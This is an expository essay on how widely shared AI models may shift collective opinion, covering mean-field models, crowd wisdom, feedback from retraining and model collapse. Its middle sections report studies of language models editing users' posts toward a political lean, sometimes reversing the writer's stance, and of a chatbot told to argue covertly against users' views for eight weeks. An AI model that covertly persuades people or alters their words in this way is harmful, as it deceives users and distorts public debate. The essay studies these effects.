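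*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, by Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), gives conditions under which a model of this kind has a single outcome. Suppose an agent always has a probability of at least ε of moving to each of the three kinds of answer, and these probabilities don't depend too strongly on what the rest of the population says. Then the shares in a large population follow the mean-field equation over any finite period, and the equation leads to the same final shares from every starting point. With ε = 0.1, for example, an agent's probabilities must shift by less than 3 percentage points when 10 percent of the population switches from one answer to another.

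These conditions exclude the naming game, in which an agent whose memory contains only one word practically never says the other. Weak conformity leaves one stable outcome, set mainly by the weights and the documents, while strong conformity can create several, in which case the starting point determines which one the population reaches. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified population in which an agent's next answer depends only on its current answer and the overall shares. Real copies read full texts, so whether the theorem applies to them depends on how much information those shares leave out.

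A language model can also compute the mean field. In MF-LLM, a simulation framework from 2025, one model repeatedly summarizes the population's recent decisions in a short text. Each simulated person, also played by a language model, reads this text before deciding. The text replaces the distribution in the mean-field equation and can convey reasons and moods that a histogram can't. But it is also another shared factor, because everyone reads the same text. Even if each simulated person received a separate summary, any leaning in the model that writes the summaries could affect all of them.

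## People who rely on the same model

In MF-LLM, the simulated people all read summaries written by one model. Real people also read text that a single model has written, edited or explained, and many ask it for advice. The weight they give the model determines whether their separate mistakes still cancel out when they share their opinions.

### When a crowd of averagers finds the truth

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study people who each start with one noisy estimate of a true value. The estimates are independent, and each is right on average. People then repeatedly average their neighbours' estimates, as in DeGroot's model, until they agree. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates:

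x(∞) = s₁x₁(0) + s₂x₂(0) + ⋯ + s_N x_N(0)

The weight sᵢ is the influence of person i, and the influences add up to 1. People have a lot of influence if influential people trust them. Golub and Jackson call a growing society wise if its consensus converges to the truth. They prove that this happens exactly when the largest influence tends to zero.

The proof is short if every starting estimate has the same variance v. The variance of the consensus is then v times the sum of the squared influences. Because the influences add up to 1, this sum is at most the largest influence and at least the square of the largest influence. The error therefore shrinks to zero if and only if the largest influence does. If nobody's influence exceeds 1 percent, the typical error of the consensus is at most a tenth of the typical error of one person's starting estimate.

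Golub and Jackson show that a society is not wise if everyone outside some group of limited size gives that group at least a certain minimum weight, even if only through intermediaries.

An assistant that everyone consults is such a group with a single member. Suppose that each person gives weight b to the assistant and the rest to other people, while the assistant gives weight g to the average opinion of the crowd and the rest to its own previous position. The assistant's influence is then

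b/(b + g)

which doesn't depend on the number of people. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from the crowd, so g is zero and the assistant's influence is 1. The crowd ends up at the assistant's position however small b is. With b = 0.05, the distance halves about every 14 rounds. Retraining the model on what people write would make g positive. But even an assistant that adopted the crowd's average in every round would keep an influence of nearly 5 percent.

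If the assistant is counted as millions of separate copies, each of which talks to a few people and has negligible influence, the theorem's condition on influence holds, but the starting estimates are no longer independent, as the theorem also requires. In the earlier example, the model overestimates a tower's height by 5 metres. If everyone's first estimate gives 30 percent of the weight to a copy's answer, the average of a very large crowd is 1.5 metres too high, even if people's own errors cancel perfectly.

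People may also mistake one source for several. For example, three friends who each asked the same assistant can easily sound like three independent sources. The people in Golub and Jackson's model average others' opinions without correcting for information they hear more than once. In laboratory experiments that their paper cites, people in three-person networks coped fairly well with simple cases but had trouble with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin.

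A shared assistant doesn't necessarily make a group less accurate. Five people who know little about towers would probably do better to copy a good model than to average their own guesses. Sharing an assistant reduces accuracy most in a large crowd whose independent mistakes would otherwise have cancelled out.

### Edits that lean one way

An assistant can influence people who never use it by rewriting what others say to them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models were told to improve a post or turn an argument into one, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, which it dropped in 2026.

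Software scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the team compared the scores before and after editing. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, edited posts on six of the topics to improve them. It moved the posts towards "in favour" on five topics and towards "against" on atheism. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, so switching to another company's editor would often not change the direction.

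These results exclude edits that reversed the writer's position, since few people would publish them, but those edits show the lean most plainly. The table gives the share of texts whose position each model reversed, for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study. In the first three rows the models improved posts, and in the last two they turned arguments into posts.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
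|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed fewer posts than Gemma, but on four of the five topics most of its reversals went in the same direction. Some reversals may have come from misread sarcasm. One post mocked alarm about cracking ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The edited version sincerely called for climate action.

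The scoring software agreed with human labels on 87 percent of posts and 90 percent of arguments. Random scoring errors would produce reversals in both directions, so they can't explain a ratio of 61 to 0.4. A systematic error is harder to exclude, because polished posts tend to sound positive and the software might score a cheerful tone as support. Tsirtsis and colleagues did check that the scores respond to political content. When they told Gemma that it held conservative views, its lean in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed, while its edits became more favourable to Donald Trump and less favourable to Hillary Clinton. The study had no human readers, who might have judged the edits differently.

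A model's stated opinion only roughly predicts how it edits people's posts. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was 0.41. The models spoke well of atheism when asked, but tended to edit posts against it. Measuring a model's stance with survey questions could therefore fail to show how it changes other people's words.

### How small edits accumulate

In DeGroot's model, people forget where they started, so even a faint constant source wins in the end. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a more realistic model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, in which people always keep some weight λ on their first opinion. The AI editor changes the opinions that they read:

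xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

yⱼ(t) = m xⱼ(t) + (1 − m) a

Here xⱼ is what person j thinks, yⱼ is what j's edited post expresses, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. The number m is now the fraction of the original opinion that survives the edit. The edit pulls the rest towards the neutral point a, the only opinion that the model leaves unchanged.

Suppose λ = 0.3, m = 0.8 and a = 0.7, and people's opinions start at an average of 0.4. One edit of everybody's starting opinion would raise the average by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.06. This is the one-off bias. Readers give a weight of 0.7 to what they read, so after the first round the average opinion has risen by only 0.042, to 0.442. In the next round, people write from these higher opinions and the model edits them again. Each round adds another 0.042 and passes on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of the shift so far. The total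 is

0.042 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + ⋯) = 0.042/0.44 ≈ 0.095

and the average opinion settles at about 0.495. The general formula is

final shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

This result holds if everyone has the same λ and each person exerts as much total influence as they receive. In the example, the factor is 0.7/0.44, about 1.6. The factor exceeds 1 whenever m(1 − λ) > λ.

We can also write the final average as a mixture of the starting average and the neutral point: 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.32 × 0.7. These weights don't depend on the number of people. In a town of a million, each resident's first opinion has a weight of less than one millionth, while the neutral point has a weight of 32 percent. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the editor as an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone has and whose opinion never changes.

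The result depends heavily on how firmly people hold to their first opinion and how much the model changes:

| λ | m | One-off bias | Factor | Final shift | Weight of the neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.6 | 0.035 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.060 | 1.6 | 0.095 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 2.1 | 0.031 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 6.2 | 0.093 | 31% |

Gentle edits have the largest factor because more of each shift carries over to the next round. In the last row the model changes only 5 percent of each opinion, which a writer would hardly notice. The final shift is still nearly as large as in the second row, because these people keep little of their first opinion.

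A single equation describes the average, so closure holds. A fixed limit also exists as long as the company does not change the model, but an update that moved the neutral point by 0.1 would eventually move the population's average by 0.032. If the question has a right answer and people's independent first estimates are correct on average, error cancellation holds only if the neutral point happens to be the right answer.

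Real edits aren't linear and real networks are uneven, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with editing functions estimated from Gemma's actual edits. In one set of simulations, 60 percent of users let the model edit every post about abortion. The average opinion always moved in the direction of the model's lean, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The formula above gives a factor this large only if λ is about 0.1 or less, so 8.9 is better read as an extreme for very impressionable people than as a forecast. The shift was largest when users started out almost evenly divided and the model favoured the smaller side.

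The simulated users accept every edit, and readers treat an edited post as the writer's sincere view. Real people may reject edits or discount posts that sound machine-written. The factor describes the effect of repeated exposure only if people respond as the model assumes, which the study didn't measure.

### One line in Grok's instructions

A platform can also place a model between a post and its reader. On the social network X, the "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to give background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature using X's published instructions and generated five explanations for each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Every explanation made three claims, and GPT-5.4 classified each of the 1,170 claims as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

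For the pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the writer's position and 10 percent opposed it. For the pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the writer's position and 4 percent opposed it. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated answers to the same post, the gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 38.

The instructions contained four guidelines, and the team removed them one at a time. One told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", where "based" is internet slang for unafraid of disapproval. This guideline widened the gap in support by 20 points. Without it, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 judged both sets of answers, with and without the guideline, so any lean of its own probably doesn't explain the change.

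The posts date from 2016 and concern a single topic, so the audit doesn't show how Grok treats politics in general. It does show that a model's lean, like Grok's behaviour in May 2025, may come from its instructions rather than its weights. Grok's explanations leaned the opposite way from Gemma's edits on the same subject. The two models might therefore partly offset each other's influence on people who use both, even though the models' edits in the first experiment mostly agreed.

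### Whether forecasters moved towards the models

A consistent lean in a model's output changes public opinion only if people absorb it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and later see who was right. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions that were already settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Hard questions probably account for part of this correlation, as in other tests. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

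Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers. But they had also moved towards the actual outcome, as expected when more information becomes available, and the models' answers also tended towards the outcome. After allowing for the outcome, the community had moved 2.3 percent of the way towards the models' answers (95 percent interval −2.7 to 7.3 percent).

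This is weak evidence that the transfer is zero. If the true pull was 2.3 percent, a study of this size had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be needed. The timing further weakens the test, because people had only had two months to get used to ChatGPT and none of the three models existed yet. The test therefore works only if the early ChatGPT made mistakes similar to theirs.

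Metaculus is also a hard place to find such an effect. Its users were much more accurate than the models, with a mean squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model, so they had good reason to ignore a chatbot. The site's community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent entries, so it would barely move if a few people copied an AI model.

A third comparison is between the community's and the models' patterns of mistakes across five subjects, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for example, people overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25.0 points and the models by 24.9. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28, but with five subjects and only 60 questions in the later period, the change could easily be due to chance. The earlier resemblance is more interesting, though it also rests on just five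 subjects. Spiro suggests that the models learned people's biases from text that people had written.

If so, looking for movement may be the wrong test. In the editing model, the one-off bias is (1 − m)(a − the starting average), which is zero if the neutral point equals what people already think. The model then moves nobody, but it makes the crowd slower to correct a mistake. For example, if λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, and new evidence moves everyone's own view by 0.1, the average opinion moves by only 0.068, because 32 percent of the weight is still on the old position.

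### Covert argument and open argument

Experiments can separate a model's influence from that of the news. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave them a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single conversation afterwards in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

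Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

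The result also gives a rough estimate of b, the strength of an assistant's pull in Taylor's model, which an earlier example set at 1 percent a day. If we treat 1 point as a hundredth of the way to the opposite side, eight weeks of covert argument correspond to a pull of about 0.02 percent a day, about a fiftieth of the earlier figure. At that rate, with nothing pulling the other way, people would take about ten years to move half the distance. The pull could be stronger on subjects that people often ask about, since this one may have come up rarely for many participants.

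AI models can be persuasive in open conversation, but the experiments described here differ from everyday use because the operators had told the AI to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly, and trained experts could match it when it had to write at human speed and length. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with GPT-4o changed views 41 percent more than a fixed message from the same model, and that 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

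Without such an instruction, the effect can disappear. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models that argued a side with models that only discussed a political topic. Arguing a side moved people's answers by 10.6 points more than discussion did. The ordinary discussions had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. These discussions are the more relevant case for a shared stance that no operator intended, and the result suggests that a lean in the weights doesn't by itself change people's minds in one conversation.

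People may still resist persuasion by AI less than persuasion by each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it.

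### A small shift that everyone shares

A shift of one percentage point is small for one person, but its effect on a population depends on whether everyone moves the same way. The chatbot in the covert experiment argued against each participant's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. In an evenly divided public, those pushes would largely cancel in the average and slightly reduce disagreement, whereas a model with one stance would push everyone towards the same side.

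Suppose such a model moves each person's chance of saying yes from 50 to 51 percent, and people decide independently. In a group of 100, nobody would notice, since chance alone typically moves the share of yes answers by 5 points. In a group of 2,500, chance typically moves it by 1 point, as much as the model does. Among a million people, chance typically moves it by only 0.05 points, so the model's effect is twenty times as large.

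The shift's importance depends on how close the vote is. It would reverse a referendum with 49.5 percent support but not one with 40 percent. It is also small compared with ordinary changes in opinion, such as those a recession or a scandal can cause. We don't know whether such shifts build up over years, since the experiment lasted eight weeks and persuasion partly fades.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. This is a fair challenge for deliberate campaigns, because one that could move voters by 20 points would probably show up in election results. A shared lean of 1 point would be much harder to see. If nearly everyone uses the same few models, there is no unaffected group to compare them with, and 1 point is less than the standard error of a national poll of 1,000 people, which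 is about 1.6 points.

### Expertise, adoption and other sources

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that people must both receive a message and accept it to be persuaded. Expertise mainly affects acceptance. A forecaster with a good record can recognise a poor answer, but someone asking about an unfamiliar tax may have nothing to compare the answer with. We therefore can't infer from the Metaculus results how much the general public absorbs. Researchers could test this by giving an assistant to randomly chosen people in several populations with different levels of knowledge, and seeing whether their errors become more alike.

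Adoption limits how many people receive the message, but in the editing model the edits also affect readers who never use the tool. If users and non-users mix freely, they end up with the same average opinion, and the pull towards the neutral point is proportional to the fraction of people who let the model edit their posts. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the neutral point's weight is 32 percent when everyone uses the tool, 22 percent when 60 percent of people do, and 4.5 percent when 10 percent do.

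Shared advice can change what people do without changing what they believe. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly chose some to spend up to five minutes talking to an AI assistant about inflation. Most people asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to spend less. The advice changed both planned and actual spending but left people's uncertainty and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged, so an opinion survey would have missed most of the effect. Spending less may be sensible for one household, but if millions get the same advice in the same month, shops everywhere lose sales.

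Other sources of information reduce the influence of any single assistant. In Taylor's model with several outside sources, the average opinion settles at the average of the sources' positions, weighted by the strength of their pull. If an assistant provides a tenth of the total pull, a lean of 20 points in its answers moves the average opinion by 2 points. This protection requires the other sources to be independent of the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that media outlets already use language models to write copy, and that policymakers, lawyers and doctors use them to research and summarise. If sources with another 30 percent of the pull came to share the assistant's lean, that lean would have 40 percent of the total and would move the average opinion by 8 points.

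## Models retrained on the opinions they have influenced

The people who use an assistant also write much of the text on which companies train its successors. In the examples so far, we could treat the assistant's position as an outside influence because it stayed fixed or changed for reasons unrelated to its users' opinions. That no longer works if users have adopted some of the model's views and the next model learns from what they write, because the shared factor then depends on the users' opinions. Closure can still hold, but we need a second equation for the model's output and have to solve it together with the first.

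### An assistant that learns from its users

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a retrained assistant to DeGroot's averaging model. Each person starts with one private signal about an unknown number, such as the height of a tower, and receives no further evidence. The signals are independent and right on average. The benchmark is the plain average of all the signals.

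In the first round, people average their neighbours' signals as usual, while the assistant forms its own weighted average of everyone's signals. After that, each person i and the assistant update as follows:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − β) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + β c(t)

c(t+1) = h c(t) + (1 − h) Σⱼ αⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here c(t) is the assistant's output, and β is a person's reliance on it, which may vary from person to person. The retention rate h is the share of its previous output that the assistant keeps at each update, so a high h means slow updating. The training weights αⱼ sum to 1 and are larger for people who contribute more to the training data. Under mild conditions, everyone converges to one opinion. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between this opinion and the benchmark the learning gap, and the assistant helps if it narrows this gap.

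### The weight of the first output

Suppose that everyone has the same reliance, the same influence and the same training weight. The average opinion x̄ and the assistant's output then follow two short equations:

x̄(t+1) = (1 − β) x̄(t) + β c(t)

c(t+1) = h c(t) + (1 − h) x̄(t)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − h and the second by β, then adding them, shows that (1 − h)x̄ + βc never changes. In the end x̄ and c both equal the consensus, so

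consensus = [(1 − h) x̄(1) + β c(1)] / (1 − h + β)

The long-run weight on the assistant's first output is therefore β/(1 − h + β), which is the earlier formula b/(b + g) with b = β and g = 1 − h. With unequal influence or training weights, x̄ becomes a weighted average, but the formula still holds if everyone has the same reliance. At β = 0.2, the weight is about 0.67 for h = 0.9 and 0.18 for h = 0.1. If the first output overestimates the tower by 5 metres and people are right on average, the consensus is about 3.3 metres too high with slow updating (h = 0.9) and 0.9 metres too high with fast updating (h = 0.1).

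The preceding point seems to favour fast updating, whereas the main result of Acemoglu and colleagues favours slow updating. The difference comes from what the first output contains. In their model, it is an average of the private signals, taken before people have influenced each other, and it equals the benchmark if the training weights represent the population fairly. As h approaches 1, the consensus approaches the first output whatever the network looks like, so slow updating preserves that output, including any error in it.

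### Two groups that mostly talk among themselves

Acemoglu and colleagues study the role of speed with a majority and a minority. Suppose that the majority is twice as large, and that people are five times as likely to know a given member of their own group as a given member of the other. Without an assistant, the majority's signals then have a weight of 76 percent in the consensus, although they make up only 67 percent of all signals. With an assistant and a reliance of 0.2 in both groups, the equations give:

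| Majority's share of the training weight | Its weight in the consensus, slow updating (h = 0.9) | Its weight in the consensus, fast updating (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 66% |
| 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 90% | 86% | 81% |

Representative training data, in the middle row, bring the weight closer to 67 percent at either updating speed. Data mostly from the majority worsen the distortion, especially with slow updating. An equal split corrects it almost perfectly with fast updating but overcorrects with slow updating.

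A developer who knew the network and everyone's reliance could always find training weights that help. In practice nobody knows these exactly, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for weights that help in every plausible case. They let each group's reliance take any value between 0 and 1, and let segregation vary over a wide range. They prove that some range of training weights helps in all these cases if h is above a certain threshold, but that no range does if h is below it.

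Extreme cases show why. Suppose h is 0.1 and people are 50 times as likely to know someone in their own group. If the majority hardly uses the assistant, the assistant helps only if the majority has less than about 8 percent of the training weight. If the majority relies on it almost completely and the minority hardly at all, it helps only if the majority has more than about 93 percent. No weight satisfies both conditions. At h = 0.99, any majority weight from about 59 to 67 percent helps in all cases with a ratio between 5 and 50. The threshold for h in this example is about 0.984, so even h = 0.9 is far too fast.

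The theorem depends on the two groups differing so much in how heavily they rely on the assistant. If both groups rely on it equally, the same equations give a consensus between the assistant's first output and the consensus that people would reach without it. Representative training data then help no matter how quickly the assistant is updated. Knowing who uses an assistant may therefore be as valuable as updating it slowly.

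The theorem also compares learning gaps regardless of how large they are. With a million people and independent signals, the average signal in each group is already very close to the truth, so giving one group too much weight does little harm. Golub and Jackson call this case wise. The wrong weights matter more when groups are small or when members of a group share an error, but if they share an error, the plain average of all signals is also a poor benchmark.

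### One global assistant or several local ones

To compare global and local assistants, Acemoglu and colleagues add a second topic. Each group has signals about only one topic. The correct answer to both is 1, and people without a signal start at 0. A local assistant covers one topic and learns only from the group that has signals about it. That group also relies on the assistant more than the other group does. People learn more about both topics with local assistants than with none.

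Replacing the local assistants with one global assistant that has the same training weights for both topics worsens learning about at least one topic. If the majority's opinions have weight p in the consensus on each topic, the consensus misses the truth by 1 − p on the majority's topic and by p on the minority's. These two errors add up to 1, whereas with local assistants they always add up to less than 1.

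Suppose h = 0.9 for the two groups in the table, and the informed group's reliance on each local assistant is 0.3 while the other group's is 0.1. The errors are then 0.05 on the majority's topic and 0.21 on the minority's. A global assistant with representative data and a reliance of 0.2 gives errors of 0.31 and 0.69 on the same topics.

These errors are large partly because the model treats people who know nothing as firmly believing 0, and because its global assistant cannot take account of who knows what. A language model can draw on doctors' writing for a medical question and farmers' writing for one about soil, even though the same weights produce both answers. But local assistants that companies build from one base model may all inherit its mistakes. The theorem is therefore a better argument for matching training data to the topic than for having many separate models.

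### Counting the same evidence twice

Feedback can also make people too confident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who keep receiving new evidence about an unknown number. They combine it with the assistant's estimate as if that estimate were independent, although it already includes their own earlier opinions. The assistant likewise treats its users' opinions as independent of its own earlier estimates.

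Let u be the fraction of each user's stated certainty that the assistant accepts, and v the fraction of the assistant's certainty that users accept. With one assistant and N − 1 users, each trip from the users to the assistant and back multiplies the apparent strength of old evidence by (N − 1)uv. If this factor is above 1, the apparent strength of old evidence grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the population becomes certain of a wrong value. If it is 1 or less, users converge to the truth.

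With 100 users, values of u and v just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But the assistant may trust each user less as the number of users rises. If it gives all its users together only as much weight as one source, u is 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier is v. Lock-in then requires people to trust the assistant's stated certainty more than their own.

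Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people and an authority that summarised their views, using GPT-4.1 nano for every role. On four contested topics, opinions ended close to 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence about feedback, because copies of one model often drift towards a shared position even without it. Repeating the simulation with an authority that ignored the group would show how much the feedback added.

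Qiu and colleagues' data from real users are more informative. In about 838,000 conversations on a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster, or to rise more slowly, when the site switched to a new model version. Among the most active users, variety declined on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage. A new version may also change what people use the site for, and it could influence users without having learned anything from them.

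### Training on generated text

Most retraining experiments leave people out and train a model directly on text from its predecessor. *RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to illustrate the basic problem. If ten rolls include no 2 and we reweight the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a loop without real data ends in a single outcome, and each outcome's probability of winning equals its original share. The voter model ends the same way.

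As in that model, chance alone removes common views very slowly when the number of answers is large, but rare views can disappear quickly. If each generation learns from 10,000 independent answers, a view that appears in one answer in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first generation.

Damage appears much sooner in experiments. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained two small models for five generations, each time only on text from the previous generation. Control models received the same amount of training on fresh human text. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. On unseen human text, final perplexity was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times the control's for Gemma-2-2B. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports a similar decline in a code-writing model over ten generations.

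Some of the fastest losses may come from shared random draws. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that common software gives every request in a batch the same random numbers if the programmer sets one seed for the whole batch. If the next generation uses the same seed, those numbers favour the same phrases again, and training makes the phrases more likely each time. In one small model, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. With a separate seed for each request, it stayed above 0.99, but three of the eight models still became incoherent with separate seeds.

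Social biases can grow while a model appears to improve. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on biographies that it had completed itself. The gap in how well it recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five, while perplexity on the training text kept improving. The model had written much of that text, so it could predict it easily. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth.

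Keeping the original human data limits the damage. In the language-model experiments of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), models degraded when generated text replaced earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. *Position* (2025) argues that deleting all old data after each round is unrealistic, and that developers' standard practices avoid the most widely discussed forms of collapse. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) even reports modest gains on some tests for models trained on their own text.

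Keeping the original human data in the training set limits the buildup of random errors but only slows the growth of a consistent bias. Suppose each generation's text adds an independent sampling error with variance v to the share of some opinion. If new text replaces the old each time, the variance in the training data is about 10v after ten generations. If each generation instead adds a batch the same size as the original human batch, and all batches are kept, the variance never exceeds about 0.65v. Now suppose each generation's text leans δ further to one side than the data it learned from. After ten generations, the training data leans 10δ with replacement and about 2δ with accumulation. The lean keeps growing slowly with accumulation, reaching about 4.2δ after a hundred generations. If human text always makes up half of the data, the lean never exceeds δ.

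This protection works only if the human text is free of the model's influence. Text from before the first chatbots meets that condition, but it contains old opinions. Some of the people who wrote the newer text had already consulted the model or let it edit their posts.

### Stubborn people and yearly releases

The results on updating speed assume that people keep averaging forever and eventually forget their first opinions. If they instead always keep some weight λ on their first opinions, as in the model of edited posts, the assistant's output eventually settles at the training-weighted average of current opinions for any h below 1. The assistant's first output then has no long-run weight, and h affects only how long settling takes.

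A lean that the model adds at every update does persist. If the assistant always settles at δ above the average opinion, and everyone has equal influence and equal training weight, the lean raises the final average opinion by (1 − λ)βδ/λ. With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the increase is 0.02 for λ = 0.3 but 0.19 for λ = 0.05. Retraining on users' opinions can therefore amplify a small lean considerably if people hold their first opinions loosely (small λ).

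The model also assumes that one number is the right answer for everybody. Contested questions have no such number, so for them the learning gap can only show whether some groups have more influence than their size justifies. Even on factual questions, the equations leave out much of what corrects mistakes in practice. People see new evidence, and language models learn from measurements and reference works as well as opinions.

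Companies usually keep a model's weights fixed for months rather than retraining it after every round of conversation, so the effect of retraining depends on how far people's opinions move between releases. By the rough estimate from the covert persuasion experiment, an assistant moves people 0.02 percent of the way towards its position each day, or about 7 percent in a year. A successor trained only on their opinions at the end of that year would still reflect about 93 percent of what they originally thought. If the assistant moved them 1 percent of the way each day, the successor would learn almost nothing except its predecessor's position.
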